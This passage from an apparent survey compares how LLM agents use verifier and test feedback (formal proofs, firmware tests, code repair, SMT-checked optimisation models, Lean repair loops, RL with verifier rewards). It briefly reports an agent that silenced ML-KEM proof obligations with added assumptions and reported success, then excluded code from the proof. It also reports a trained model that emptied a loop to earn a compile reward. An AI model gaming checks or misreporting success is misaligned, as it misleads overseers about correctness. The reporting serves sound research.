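| Timing tests | Running time does not appear to depend on secret data | Leaks that the test runs do not trigger |

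The timing tests are there because an encryption program can return the right output and still reveal its key through how long it takes to run, which no proof about outputs can detect.

Two defects passed GNATprove. The first was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. One routine spreads a message over a list of numbers, and the agent's version always put two bits in each number, which is right only for the scheme's smallest setting. The known-answer tests for that setting passed, but those for the larger settings exposed the error.

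The second defect was in the agent's implementation of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. Both computers derive their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order: a shared secret $K$, a hash $H$ of the opening exchange, a letter $X$ that labels the key, and a session identifier. The agent's code put $X$ before $H$. The opening handshake still succeeded, because it depends only on $H$, but OpenSSH and the agent's program derived different keys, so the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had tested its program only against a copy of itself, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

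For both modules, the agents had proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflow and out-of-bounds access, so GNATprove had no description of the right output to check the code against. Philipp nevertheless presents the FrodoKEM defect as a correct proof of a wrong specification. A fuller specification could have caught both defects, but an agent that misreads a standard may write the same mistake into the specification. Other people had made the published test data and OpenSSH, so these didn't contain the agent's mistake.

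A human supervisor gave general direction and chose between the agents' proposals, but wrote no code, specifications or proofs. FrodoKEM, the SSH prototype and a third module, the encryption scheme ML-KEM, took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model costs in total. A junior developer had needed about six weeks (240 working hours) to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM, while the agents' version took roughly 6 hours of supervision. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, where the lower figure allows for review and for preparing the agents' instructions. The estimate is based on one developer and one module, and Philipp calls it illustrative only.

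The supervisor also had to watch for cheating. When an agent could not prove some obligations in ML-KEM, it added assumptions that silenced them and reported success. Philipp then told the agent not to do this, and it began excluding parts of the code from the proof instead. Exclusions could not be banned automatically, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. Philipp did not run the agents with any check switched off, so we know which check caught these defects but not how much each check improved the software overall.

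### Writing tests or being told the error

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better with their own checks or with someone else's. Its five tasks concern firmware, the software that controls a device, and each starts from a description in plain English. In the simplest, the controller must turn a pump on when a tank's level drops below 30 and off when it rises above 80. Between those levels the pump must keep its last setting, and it must turn off if the sensor sends nothing for more than a second. The hardest task is a timed sequence of filtering, settling and draining that has to recover from disturbances.

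The firmware runs on a simulated microcontroller connected to a simulated tank or heater, and hidden tests decide whether it passes. There are four conditions:

- **Blind:** the agent submits once, without the tools for checking its work.
- **Own checks:** the agent can build, test and run the firmware as often as it likes, but it submits once and learns nothing from the hidden tests.
- **Pass or fail:** the agent can resubmit, and learns only whether each submission passed.
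- **Full feedback:** the agent can resubmit, and sees the details of each hidden test failure.

Seven models tried each task three times in each condition, with an hour per run. The table gives the number of passes out of 15.

| Model | Blind | Own checks | Pass or fail | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
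| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All (out of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

The agents' own checks added only 2 passes in 105, which is the difference between the first two columns. Letting the agents resubmit, with a yes-or-no answer each time, added 9 passes, though some of those may have come from having more tries. The last step still lets them resubmit and changes only what they learn, and it added another 8.

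The difference was clearest for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which gained nothing from its own checks but passed more than twice as often when it saw what had failed. It could often repair errors it knew about but rarely found them itself. An agent's tests tend to have the same gaps as its code. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe an agent that tests the pump at low and high levels but forgets the middle range or the timeout. Running such tests more often does not help. Qwen3.5-9B ran its own tests 38.5 times per task on average and passed twice, while GPT-5.4 ran them 2.6 times and passed 14 times.

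García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that 15 runs per cell could reliably detect only differences of about 45 points or more, so GPT-5.4-mini's drop from 10 to 8 may well be chance. The totals are steadier but come from the same five tasks. The second condition may also not have worked as described, because the rules allowed one submission but the results list an average of 6.6 hidden evaluations per run for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The simulator also leaves out problems that occur only on real devices, such as irregular sensor timing, communication delays and start-up faults.

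### Test results compared with "the code is wrong"

If a bare failure signal already helps, the details of the failure may add less than expected. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this by giving models a faulty Python program, one piece of feedback and one attempt at a repair. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the first version of that study with 394 tasks and two models from 2024.

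The replication compared four kinds of feedback. Test feedback reports the failing tests. Compiler feedback comes from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code without running it. Simulated human feedback is a comment from GPT-4o-mini acting as a reviewer. Generic feedback only tells the model that the code is wrong and asks for a fix. Each table cell gives the percentage of programs repaired in the replication, then in the original.

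| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 60.4 / 61.7 | 66.6 / 65.0 |
| Generic | 57.5 / 58.2 | 62.5 / 63.5 |
| Compiler | 54.1 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 58.9 |
| Simulated human | 50.2 / 50.1 | 56.0 / 55.8 |

In both studies, test feedback works best for both models and generic feedback comes second, and each model's average in the replication is within a percentage point of the original. The results differ on the easier tasks, which come from HumanEval. In the original study, GPT-4o repaired 85.6% of these programs with test feedback and 81.0% with generic feedback, while in the replication it repaired 78.7% and 79.3%. GPT-4o's gain from test feedback in the replication came entirely from the tasks based on real projects, where it repaired 42.1% with test feedback and 35.7% with generic feedback.

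In both studies, test feedback beat generic feedback by only 1.5 to 4.1 points. This gain may overstate the value of test feedback, because the feedback includes expected answers from the same tests used to judge the repair.

The lead of test feedback over generic feedback grows a little over several rounds. In a later version of their study, with 572 tasks and five models, Dai and colleagues allowed three rounds of repair. Averaged equally over the models and the three task sets, test feedback repaired 59.2% of programs after one round and 65.7% after three, while generic feedback repaired 54.6% and 58.3%. Most of the gain came in the second round. Lalonde and colleagues could not repeat the first version's experiment with several rounds, because the list of tasks and some of the tests were not public.

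The later version also had two simulated reviewers, one that had seen the correct solution and one that had not. In the single-round experiment, models repaired 62.9% of programs with comments from the first reviewer and 48.8% with comments from the second. They repaired 53.1% with generic feedback, so a plausible but wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis.

Lalonde and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 faulty Java programs. It repaired 43 of 50 logical errors with generic feedback, 41 with test feedback and 37 with simulated human feedback. It repaired 47 of 50 compilation errors with compiler feedback, 46 with generic feedback and 39 with simulated human feedback. The results for test and compiler feedback did not differ significantly from those for generic feedback.

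One likely reason is that the Java tests mostly reported only that a condition was false, not the value the program had returned, which adds little to the generic message. The comparison with Python is loose, however. GPT-4o-mini created the Java bugs, converted the tests, wrote the reviewer's comments and made the repairs, so the bugs may have been of a kind it could easily fix.

### Programs that run and solve the wrong problem

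For some tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance. An optimisation model describes a decision, such as how many of each toy to make from a limited stock of wood, using variables, constraints and an objective to maximise or minimise. A language model can translate an English description into such a model and write code that passes it to a solver. If the language model forgets a constraint, the solver still returns a number, but for a different problem.

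*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these silent errors with visible errors, which crash the program or leave it without a solution. Three rounds of self-review by the language model fixed 66.7% of the visible errors and 21.4% of the silent ones, which were also more common. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an optimization model that the solver could solve in 91.1% of cases and a correct one in 0.5% of cases.

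*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an SMT solver to look for silent errors. The language model describes the problem twice, once as mathematics and once as code. The solver compares the two versions as VERIMED compares its translations of a requirement, by searching for a plan that one allows and the other forbids. It also searches for two plans that the versions rank differently. Finding either proves that the versions don't match.

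One of their examples concerns a maker of toy boats, planes, trains and trucks. The written model requires at least as many planes as boats, but the code requires at least as many boats as planes. Both return 623, the right answer. Trucks earn 0.7 per unit of wood, more than any other toy, and there are 890 units of wood, so no plan can earn more than 623. The best plan makes 89 trucks and nothing else, which satisfies both versions of the rule. The SMT solver still finds the error, because the written model allows a plan with one plane and nothing else, and the code does not.

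Such coincidences are common. Zhang and colleagues altered reference models, for example by deleting a constraint or changing a coefficient, and the SMT solver proved that 10,781 of the altered models differed from the originals. Comparing final answers missed 43.8% of these changes, and 53.5% of those that deleted a constraint.

ORSMT repairs a mismatch by generating new code from the mathematics, or new mathematics from the code, without calling a language model. It can also send the counterexample to a language model for revision, and it then checks the result again. In the toy example, regenerating either the code or the mathematics removes the mismatch, but only the English description can show which rule is right.

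Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT on 3,034 problems, each attempted by six models from the Qwen2.5 family. The share of outputs whose mathematics and code matched rose from 43.2% to 88.2%, and the share with a correct answer rose from 27.1% to 40.2%. The first rise follows largely from the method, since code generated from a wrong mathematical model still matches it. Of the 7,857 pairs that direct reconstruction brought into agreement, 1,717 have constraints that no plan can satisfy. For the correct-answer figures, ORSMT kept any number that the original program had returned, right or wrong, so all the newly correct answers came from outputs that had returned no number. The second rise therefore does not show that ORSMT fixes silent errors.

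The fairer test covers 1,905 outputs in which the SMT solver had proved a mismatch. The same 14-billion-parameter model revised all of them, and the table gives the percentage that ended up matched and correct.

| Source of feedback | Matched and correct (%) |
|---|---|
| ReLoop, which runs the program and varies its data | 44.8 |
| Opt-Verifier, which relies on a language model's judgement | 49.4 |
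| ORSMT, one direct revision | 46.4 |
| ORSMT, with a review of each requirement | 49.6 |
| ORSMT, vote among five revisions | 50.9 |

The vote's lead over Opt-Verifier could be due to chance. Its lead over ReLoop is larger, but the vote had five revisions per output and ReLoop had one. With one direct revision, ORSMT led ReLoop by 1.6 points.

Comparing the two versions also cannot reveal a requirement that both leave out. In another example, a company must choose the cheapest set of tour packages that meets capacity limits and minimum quality standards. The mathematics and the code both omitted the quality standards, so the cheapest plan was to offer no tours, at a cost of zero. To catch this, ORSMT translates each requirement in the English text into a formula and uses the SMT solver to look for a plan that the optimization model allows but the requirement forbids. With the quality standards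 restored, the cheapest plan costs 16,300, the correct answer. This check depends on translating the English correctly, which is the step the language model got wrong.

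## Repairing a failed attempt or starting afresh

After a failed attempt, a loop can ask the model to repair the code or to start afresh from the original prompt. A repair can keep whatever the failed attempt got right and use the checker's result. A fresh attempt has a much shorter prompt and isn't tied to the failed approach. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) began the practice of comparing the two at an equal budget. According to Li and Li, the gains from repair were modest once the compute it used was counted, and they varied with the benchmark, the difficulty and the model.

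### What a repair has to achieve

Suppose that a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each repair with probability $q$. A loop of $k$ rounds makes one fresh attempt and then $k-1$ repairs. It fails only if all of them fail, so its success rate is

$$L_k = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)^{k-1}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$ and $k = 5$, the loop succeeds 63% of the time and five fresh attempts succeed 41% of the time. If each repair uses as much of the budget as three fresh attempts, a budget of five fresh attempts covers only the first attempt and one repair, and the loop's success rate falls to 28%. Using the remainder for one more fresh attempt raises that to 35%, still below 41%.

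In general, a repair that costs as much as $c$ fresh attempts is worth buying only if

$$1 - q < (1-p)^c.$$

If each fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, a repair that takes as much compute as two fresh attempts must succeed more than 19% of the time to be the better choice. The threshold rises to 27% if the repair takes as much compute as three attempts and 41% if it takes as much as five.

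These numbers are illustrative, and real problems differ in difficulty. Suppose again that half the problems in a benchmark have $p = 0$ and half have $p = 0.2$. Problems with $p = 0$ make up a larger share of those that remain after one failure, so a second fresh attempt succeeds 8.9% of the time, compared with 10% for the first. After five failures, a fresh attempt succeeds 4.9% of the time. A fair test therefore compares repairs with fresh attempts on the same failed problems, because the success rate of first attempts overstates how often fresh attempts would solve them. The formula also assumes that $q$ stays constant, but a model that keeps returning to the same idea will have a lower $q$ in later rounds.

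### One failed proof and several prompts

The eleven-problem experiment by Li and Li, in which repair did worse than fresh attempts, leaves open which part of the repair prompt is responsible. They investigated this on a larger set of Lean problems, using two models whose weights they left unchanged. Qwen3.6-27B is a general-purpose model, run with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. The problems came from miniF2F, and Qwen had solved each of them in fewer than a quarter of its attempts in an earlier screening. Li and Li tested Qwen on 167 problems and DeepSeek-Prover on 137 of those.

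For each problem, Li and Li took one failed proof by the model under test, together with Lean's error message. They wrote prompts with the failed proof, the error message, both or neither, and drew four independent answers to each prompt. They counted a problem as solved if Lean accepted at least one of the four. Using the same failure for every prompt prevented luck in the first attempt from favouring one prompt over another.

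They also used two controls. One replaced the error message with a message from another problem that had the same type of error and roughly the same length. The other replaced the failed proof with a failed proof of another theorem. The table gives the number of problems solved. Every prompt contained the theorem and the instruction "Produce a correct, complete proof."

| Added to the prompt | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
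|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the model's own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, own failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, own failed proof and a wrong error message | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |
| Notice and the right error message, no proof | 41 | 30 |
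| Notice and a wrong error message, no proof | 47 | 32 |

Adding a model's own failed proof to the notice cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18 for Qwen and from 35 to 14 for DeepSeek-Prover. After correction for multiple comparisons, the drop is clearly significant for DeepSeek-Prover but just misses the usual threshold for Qwen (p = 0.055). A failed proof of another theorem did not cause such a drop, so neither the longer prompt nor the presence of faulty Lean code can explain the loss.

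The models often copied the failed proofs in their prompts. When shown its own failed proof, Qwen returned it unchanged in 16.6% of its answers, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When the prompt instead contained a failed proof of another theorem, they returned their own earlier proof in only 0.6% and 1.6% of answers, respectively.

For Qwen, adding the right error message to the failed proof raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40. A wrong message raised it only to 27, so Qwen made some use of the message's content. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from either message. When the prompt left out the failed proof, the right message did no better than a wrong one for either model.

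None of the feedback prompts clearly beat a plain retry. When Qwen was shown the failed proof and the right error, it produced 106 accepted answers out of 668, compared with 110 for the plain retry, and the 106 came from fewer problems.

The choice of baseline affects this result as much as the feedback does. Qwen solved 15 problems with only the theorem in the prompt, and 45 once the five-word instruction was added. Repair solved 40, so an experimenter who compared it with the bare prompt might have credited the improvement to the error messages.

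### Obsolete syntax

Of Qwen's 167 fixed failures, 50 used Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. Most of the effects of feedback on Qwen come from those 50.

| Added to the prompt | Lean 3 failures (50) | Other failures (117) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 31 | 14 |
| Notice only | 21 | 12 |
| Notice and own failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Notice, own failed proof and its error message | 25 | 15 |
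| Notice, own failed proof and a wrong error message | 15 | 12 |

The Lean 3 group contains 13 of the 15 problems that Qwen lost when it saw its failed proof, and 17 of the 22 that it regained with the right error message. Qwen imitated the old syntax, using the Lean 3 keyword `begin` in 73.5% of its answers after seeing a Lean 3 proof, compared with 32.5% when the prompt contained only the notice. The error message flagged the keyword, and Qwen then often switched to Lean 4. On this test, the error message therefore helped largely by showing Qwen which version of the language to use. Li and Li identified the group only after the main experiment, so the split is exploratory.

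The other 117 failures make it less clear that copying explains the lower success rate. Qwen copied its failed proof in 15.8% of answers there, almost as often as in the Lean 3 group (18.5%), but lost only two solved problems, perhaps because it had so few to lose. Li and Li treat copying as a sign that the failed proof steers the model, but do not claim that copying causes the lower success rate.

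DeepSeek-Prover's failures were all in Lean 4, and changes to Lean's mathematical library may partly explain why error messages didn't help it. In 18 of its fixed failures, the error named an identifier that Lean did not recognise. All 18 names were valid in the 2024 version of the library, which its developers used to evaluate the model, but have since been renamed. An error saying that a name is unknown doesn't help a model that has never seen the new one.

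### Sixty-four attempts in a row

In the eleven-problem experiments, Li and Li ran the loop itself, so the prompt contained a growing history of failures instead of one fixed failure. Each model had its own set of eleven problems and ten runs per problem. They limited the length of the history, so later prompts held about the last seven attempts for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover, whose proofs are shorter. The table gives the percentage of runs that had succeeded after 4, 16 and 64 attempts, and the estimated success rate for the same number of fresh attempts.

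| Model | History in the prompt | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (fresh attempts) | 23.8 | 45.6 | 62.8 |
| Qwen | Failed proofs | 10.9 | 15.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen | Failed proofs and errors | 25.5 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen | Errors only | 12.7 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover | None (fresh attempts) | 22.9 | 48.2 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover | Failed proofs | 10.0 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover | Failed proofs and errors | 10.9 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
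| DeepSeek-Prover | Errors only | 23.6 | 47.3 | 67.3 |

Qwen's repair loop did as well as fresh attempts for the first four rounds and then did worse. Repetition is a likely reason. When the history contained both failed proofs and errors, 65.7% of Qwen's attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof in the same run. The rate was 73.9% with failed proofs alone and zero with errors alone. Runs that never succeeded count for more in these rates because they lasted longest, but a loop of 64 attempts with failed proofs in the history clearly tried far fewer than 64 different proofs.

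Leaving the failed proofs out of the history removed most of the damage but didn't give the loop a clear lead. DeepSeek-Prover did better with a history of wrong error messages (81.8%) than with a history of the right ones (67.3%). The difference was not statistically significant in an exact test (p = 0.063), and Li and Li don't interpret it as a benefit of wrong feedback.

The loops were at a small disadvantage because their first prompt lacked the retry instruction. When Li and Li looked only at runs whose first attempt had failed, the gap between Qwen's loops and fresh attempts was about the same, at 19.1 points instead of 18.3.

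Counting attempts rather than tokens also overstates the benefit of repair, because repair prompts are much longer. With prompts included, one repair used as many tokens as 3.8 fresh attempts for Qwen and 17 for DeepSeek-Prover, whose answers are short. By the inequality above, if a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time, a repair must succeed 33% of the time for Qwen and 83% for DeepSeek-Prover to match fresh attempts that use the same number of tokens.

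When Li and Li gave both methods 200,000 tokens per run, the loop that fed back failed proofs and errors scored 25.9 points lower than fresh attempts for Qwen and 73.5 points lower for DeepSeek-Prover. Only the Qwen gap is uncertain (p = 0.066, exact test).

### Placebo feedback for small code models

A repair prompt for an ordinary program usually contains the failed code, the test results and a request to fix it. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these parts with a placebo, a prompt that looks like feedback but contains no diagnosis. The main experiment used 378 short Python tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests, and three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model made one attempt at every task, and tasks that failed went on to as many as eight retries of one of four kinds:

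- a fresh attempt;
- a retry with the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong (the placebo);
- a retry with the failed program and the actual test output;
- the same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after up to eight retries. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers.

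| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Placebo | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Compared with the first attempt, test output seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points, but fresh attempts helped it by 18.3. Fresh attempts clearly beat the placebo for the two smaller models, while the four methods were too close to separate for the largest model. Adding test output to the placebo raised scores by between 0 and 2.6 points, and none of these gains was statistically significant. These results are for small models on short functions. The test output came from the same tests that decided the final score, which if anything should have helped the feedback conditions.

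Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its earlier program tends to make small edits to it instead of reconsidering the approach. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries produced a nearly identical one, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. A second experiment tested whether any extra code in the prompt would distract a small model. Adding two solved examples from other tasks made no measurable difference, so the harm seems to come from the model's own failed program, as it does in the Lean experiments.

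Asking for a written diagnosis made attempts less similar to each other. Of the three conditions that showed the failed program, this one worked best, at least for the two larger models, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many generated tokens as fresh attempts. For the smallest model, the diagnosis also reduced similarity but did not change the success rate, so less anchoring doesn't always mean more solved tasks.

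Verma also found that seeing the failed program does less harm as models improve. Across six set-ups, including a second family of models, the penalty was smaller where the first attempt succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.96 in magnitude. Part of this correlation arises because weaker models fail more first attempts and so retry more tasks, which means a bad way of retrying lowers their overall score more. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks that reached a retry removes this effect.

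| Model | Solved at the first attempt (%) | Penalty over all tasks (points) | Penalty over retried tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion, full precision | 56.1 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion, compressed | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11 |
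| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.9 | 1.9 | 7 |

The penalty per retried task is roughly constant for the four smallest set-ups and lower for the two largest. This still suggests that the harm fades with better models, but the evidence comes from only two models.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied harder cases with even smaller models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each of the 290 cases paired a model with a Python task on which eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests. The model made four new attempts per case with each kind of prompt, and an attempt counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests.

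| Prompt | Cases solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| The task alone (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failed test cases | 26 |
| Failed test cases only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic reminders | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Fresh attempts solved 25 cases that attempts given only the failed program did not, and missed 7 that those attempts solved. Adding the failed test cases to the prompt recovered the whole loss. Generic reminders, matched to the test cases in layout and number, recovered little of it, so the content of the tests mattered. Length can't explain this difference, because the two prompts were almost equally long. İşcan acknowledges that length could explain part of the gap between prompts with the failed program and prompts with only the task, because the former were more than three times as long. In a separate sample of 60 cases, generic reminders did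 better than real tests.

Even on cases that eight fresh attempts had failed to solve, the best repair prompt solved only as many as four more fresh attempts did. The counts are small and noisy, so the tie does not prove that the two are equally good. The repair prompt solved 7, 10, 4 and 5 new cases in its four rounds, and fresh attempts solved 4, 4, 7 and 11. Fresh attempts have the same chance of solving a case in every round, so the rise from 4 to 11 can only be luck.

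*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) then tested whether a system that learns from past errors could do better, using 40 hard tasks, four attempts per task and visible tests only. A controller that wrote repair prompts from learned patterns in the model's errors solved 10 tasks, while a placebo with the same layout but no error content solved 12. Training the model further on the error information did not help either. The model solved 8 tasks with that information, 8 without it, and 10 when the training data paired each error with the wrong task. Forty tasks are too few to show that the error content is useless, and İşcan does not claim that it is.

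### A loop that beat parallel attempts

Requena and colleagues found the opposite with a stronger model and harder proofs. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, on 100 Putnam problems from PutnamBench, which states them in Lean. Without feedback, extra attempts barely raised the model's success rate, and it almost never proved the hardest theorems.

They then added the parts of the loop one at a time. The simplest version showed the model only its last attempt, including the reasoning, the code and Lean's errors. This gave the largest gain, although progress slowed in later rounds as the model repeated old mistakes. Adding memory of earlier attempts gave the second-largest gain, and adding tools to search Lean's library and the web gave a smaller one.

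The notebook that AxDafny later adopted performed better than a memory that kept the last five attempts in full, and its results varied half as much between runs. It cost 10% less per round and 20% less in total, so about half of the total saving came from shorter prompts and the rest from fewer rounds.

Their error analysis suggests that the extra parts let the model spend fewer rounds on writing legal Lean and more on the mathematics. Between the simplest loop and the full system, errors from unknown names fell by 53% and syntax errors by 26%, but the number of attempts that failed because some part of the proof was still open hardly changed. The model could also leave a placeholder in a proof, and the loop would return the exact goal that remained at that point, so the model could build a long proof in pieces. A fresh attempt would throw the finished pieces away.

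The final system, with 32,000 reasoning tokens and up to fifty rounds, proved 54.7% of all PutnamBench problems. Across PutnamBench and four other problem sets, it cost an average of \$12.60 per problem, including failures.

### Why the results differ

These studies differ most obviously in the strength of their models. A failed program did the least harm to Verma's largest model, and Opus 4.5 is far stronger than any model in that study. Among the four models that Requena and colleagues tried, the stronger model in each family gained more from the loop. In Yao's Lean experiments, GPT-5.4 likewise gained much more from extra calls than GPT-5.4-mini. But Qwen3.6-27B is nearly four times the size of Verma's largest model, and its own failed proofs still hurt it. Keeping a history also hurt the much larger gpt-oss-120b in termination proofs.

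General strength doesn't determine how well a model repairs, either. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each proved about 5% of the 100 Putnam problems in twenty attempts. Inside the loop, the two Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the two Gemini models. The Gemini models often imported library files that did not exist or belonged to older versions. This was the first error in 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but in only about 1% or less of the Claude models' failed attempts. In the formula above, the four models had similar values of $p$ but very different values of $q$.

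Reasoning before answering could matter because a model can work out what went wrong before it starts copying. Li and Li switched off Qwen's reasoning, and DeepSeek-Prover's answers contained only proofs, whereas Opus 4.5 reasoned at length. Raising Opus 4.5's limit from 10,000 to 32,000 reasoning tokens improved the loop as much as doubling the number of rounds, at a much lower cost. A short written diagnosis did far less for the small models. Li and Li had Qwen write a critique of its failure, which replaced the failed proof and the error in the next prompt. Qwen then solved 42 problems, compared with 45 for a plain retry. Whether reasoning explains the difference is uncertain, because none of the studies switched it on and off while comparing repair with fresh attempts. The termination-proof experiments are some evidence against this explanation, since gpt-oss-120b reasons before it answers.

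All the Lean problems were hard for the models that attempted them, so difficulty alone does not explain why the studies' results differ. The kind of difficulty may matter more. Some of Li and Li's eleven problems were almost always solved within 64 fresh attempts, which leaves a loop nothing to add. Others were almost never solved afresh. If $p$ is close to zero, any real chance of repair is worth the compute, and the repair loop did gain on a few such problems, including one from the 1963 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most PutnamBench problems were probably of this kind, since twenty fresh attempts solved only about 5% of them. A loop is better suited to a long proof that a model can finish in stages than to a short one that it either finds or misses.

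The design of the memory clearly affects results within each study. Li and Li conclude that the best-supported choice is to discard the failed proof, and Requena and colleagues' notebook beat a history of raw attempts. These findings are compatible, since a notebook keeps lessons and drops most of the old text. But memory can't explain the whole disagreement, because Requena and colleagues' simplest loop showed Opus 4.5 its last failed proof in full and still beat parallel attempts. That prompt also included the model's earlier reasoning, while Li and Li's prompts did not.

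The last possible explanation for the loop's advantage is that Requena and colleagues compared equal numbers of sampled proofs, which favours the loop because its prompts are longer. About 70% of the tokens in their PutnamBench runs were prompt tokens, so a round used about 3.4 times as many tokens as it generated. If a fresh attempt generates as much text as a round and has a negligible prompt, fifty rounds use as many tokens as about 170 fresh attempts. Twenty fresh attempts solved about 5% of the 100 problems. Even if every problem were equally easy, the most favourable case for resampling, 170 attempts would solve about 35%, well short of the 54.7% that the final system reached.

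This estimate is rough because the 54.7% comes from the whole benchmark, with more reasoning per answer and with search tools that the fresh attempts lacked. Either the extra reasoning or the tools could have raised the baseline too. Still, the estimate suggests that longer prompts would not cancel the loop's lead with Opus 4.5, whereas with Qwen they widened its deficit. Running both methods on equal tokens with a strong reasoning model would settle the question.

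## Training models to use checker feedback

Researchers have mostly compared repair with fresh attempts on models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) stay fixed, but checker feedback can also help to change the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a verifier gives the scores, training needs no human judges.

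### From a verdict to new weights

The training methods below score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. Tan gives the standard formula. For a group of $K$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight attempts verifies and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the task.

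If each of $K$ attempts in a group succeeds independently with probability $p$, the group contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$. For eight attempts, that is 94% when $p = 0.3$ but 8% when $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. Training on a plain pass-or-fail signal therefore works best on tasks that the model sometimes solves.

To train a model to work in a loop with a checker, researchers score whole episodes, in which the model writes a draft, reads the checker's diagnostics and revises the draft, up to a fixed number of turns.

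### Credit for compiling

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no program verifies. In Tan's first scheme, a program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale of the rewards, so if three of eight programs compile and none verifies, those three have an advantage of 1.29, the same as if each had earned 1. On hard tasks, this reward trains the model to write Dafny that compiles, whether or not the program makes progress on the proof.

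Tan used a similar scheme to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a loop of up to four attempts. After a failure, the next prompt contained the task, the last program and Dafny's diagnostics. The reward for success on attempt $t$ was $0.75^{t-1}$, or about 0.42 on the fourth attempt. Compiling still earned 0.1, and altering the specification carried a penalty of 0.5.

The share of held-out tasks that the model verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end. Much of the early progress was in following the required format. The share of answers that did not follow it fell from about 70% to 1% or 2% over training, and the share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%.

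The model hardly learned to repair. Of Tan's 320 validation episodes, 87 succeeded on the first attempt, and only 3 of the other 233 ended in a verified program. In the training logs, 293 of the 558 episodes that began with a failure ended in empty or nearly empty edits. On one task, the model first wrote a real loop with a faulty invariant, then replaced it with an empty body. The empty body compiled, so it received the same 0.1 reward as the loop.

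Tan also compares the 31.1% with 9.7% from an earlier run without feedback. This comparison doesn't measure the value of feedback, because the earlier run used a 7-billion-parameter model tested with one attempt per task, and its 9.7% is an average reward that includes credit for compiling.

### Learning from repaired proofs

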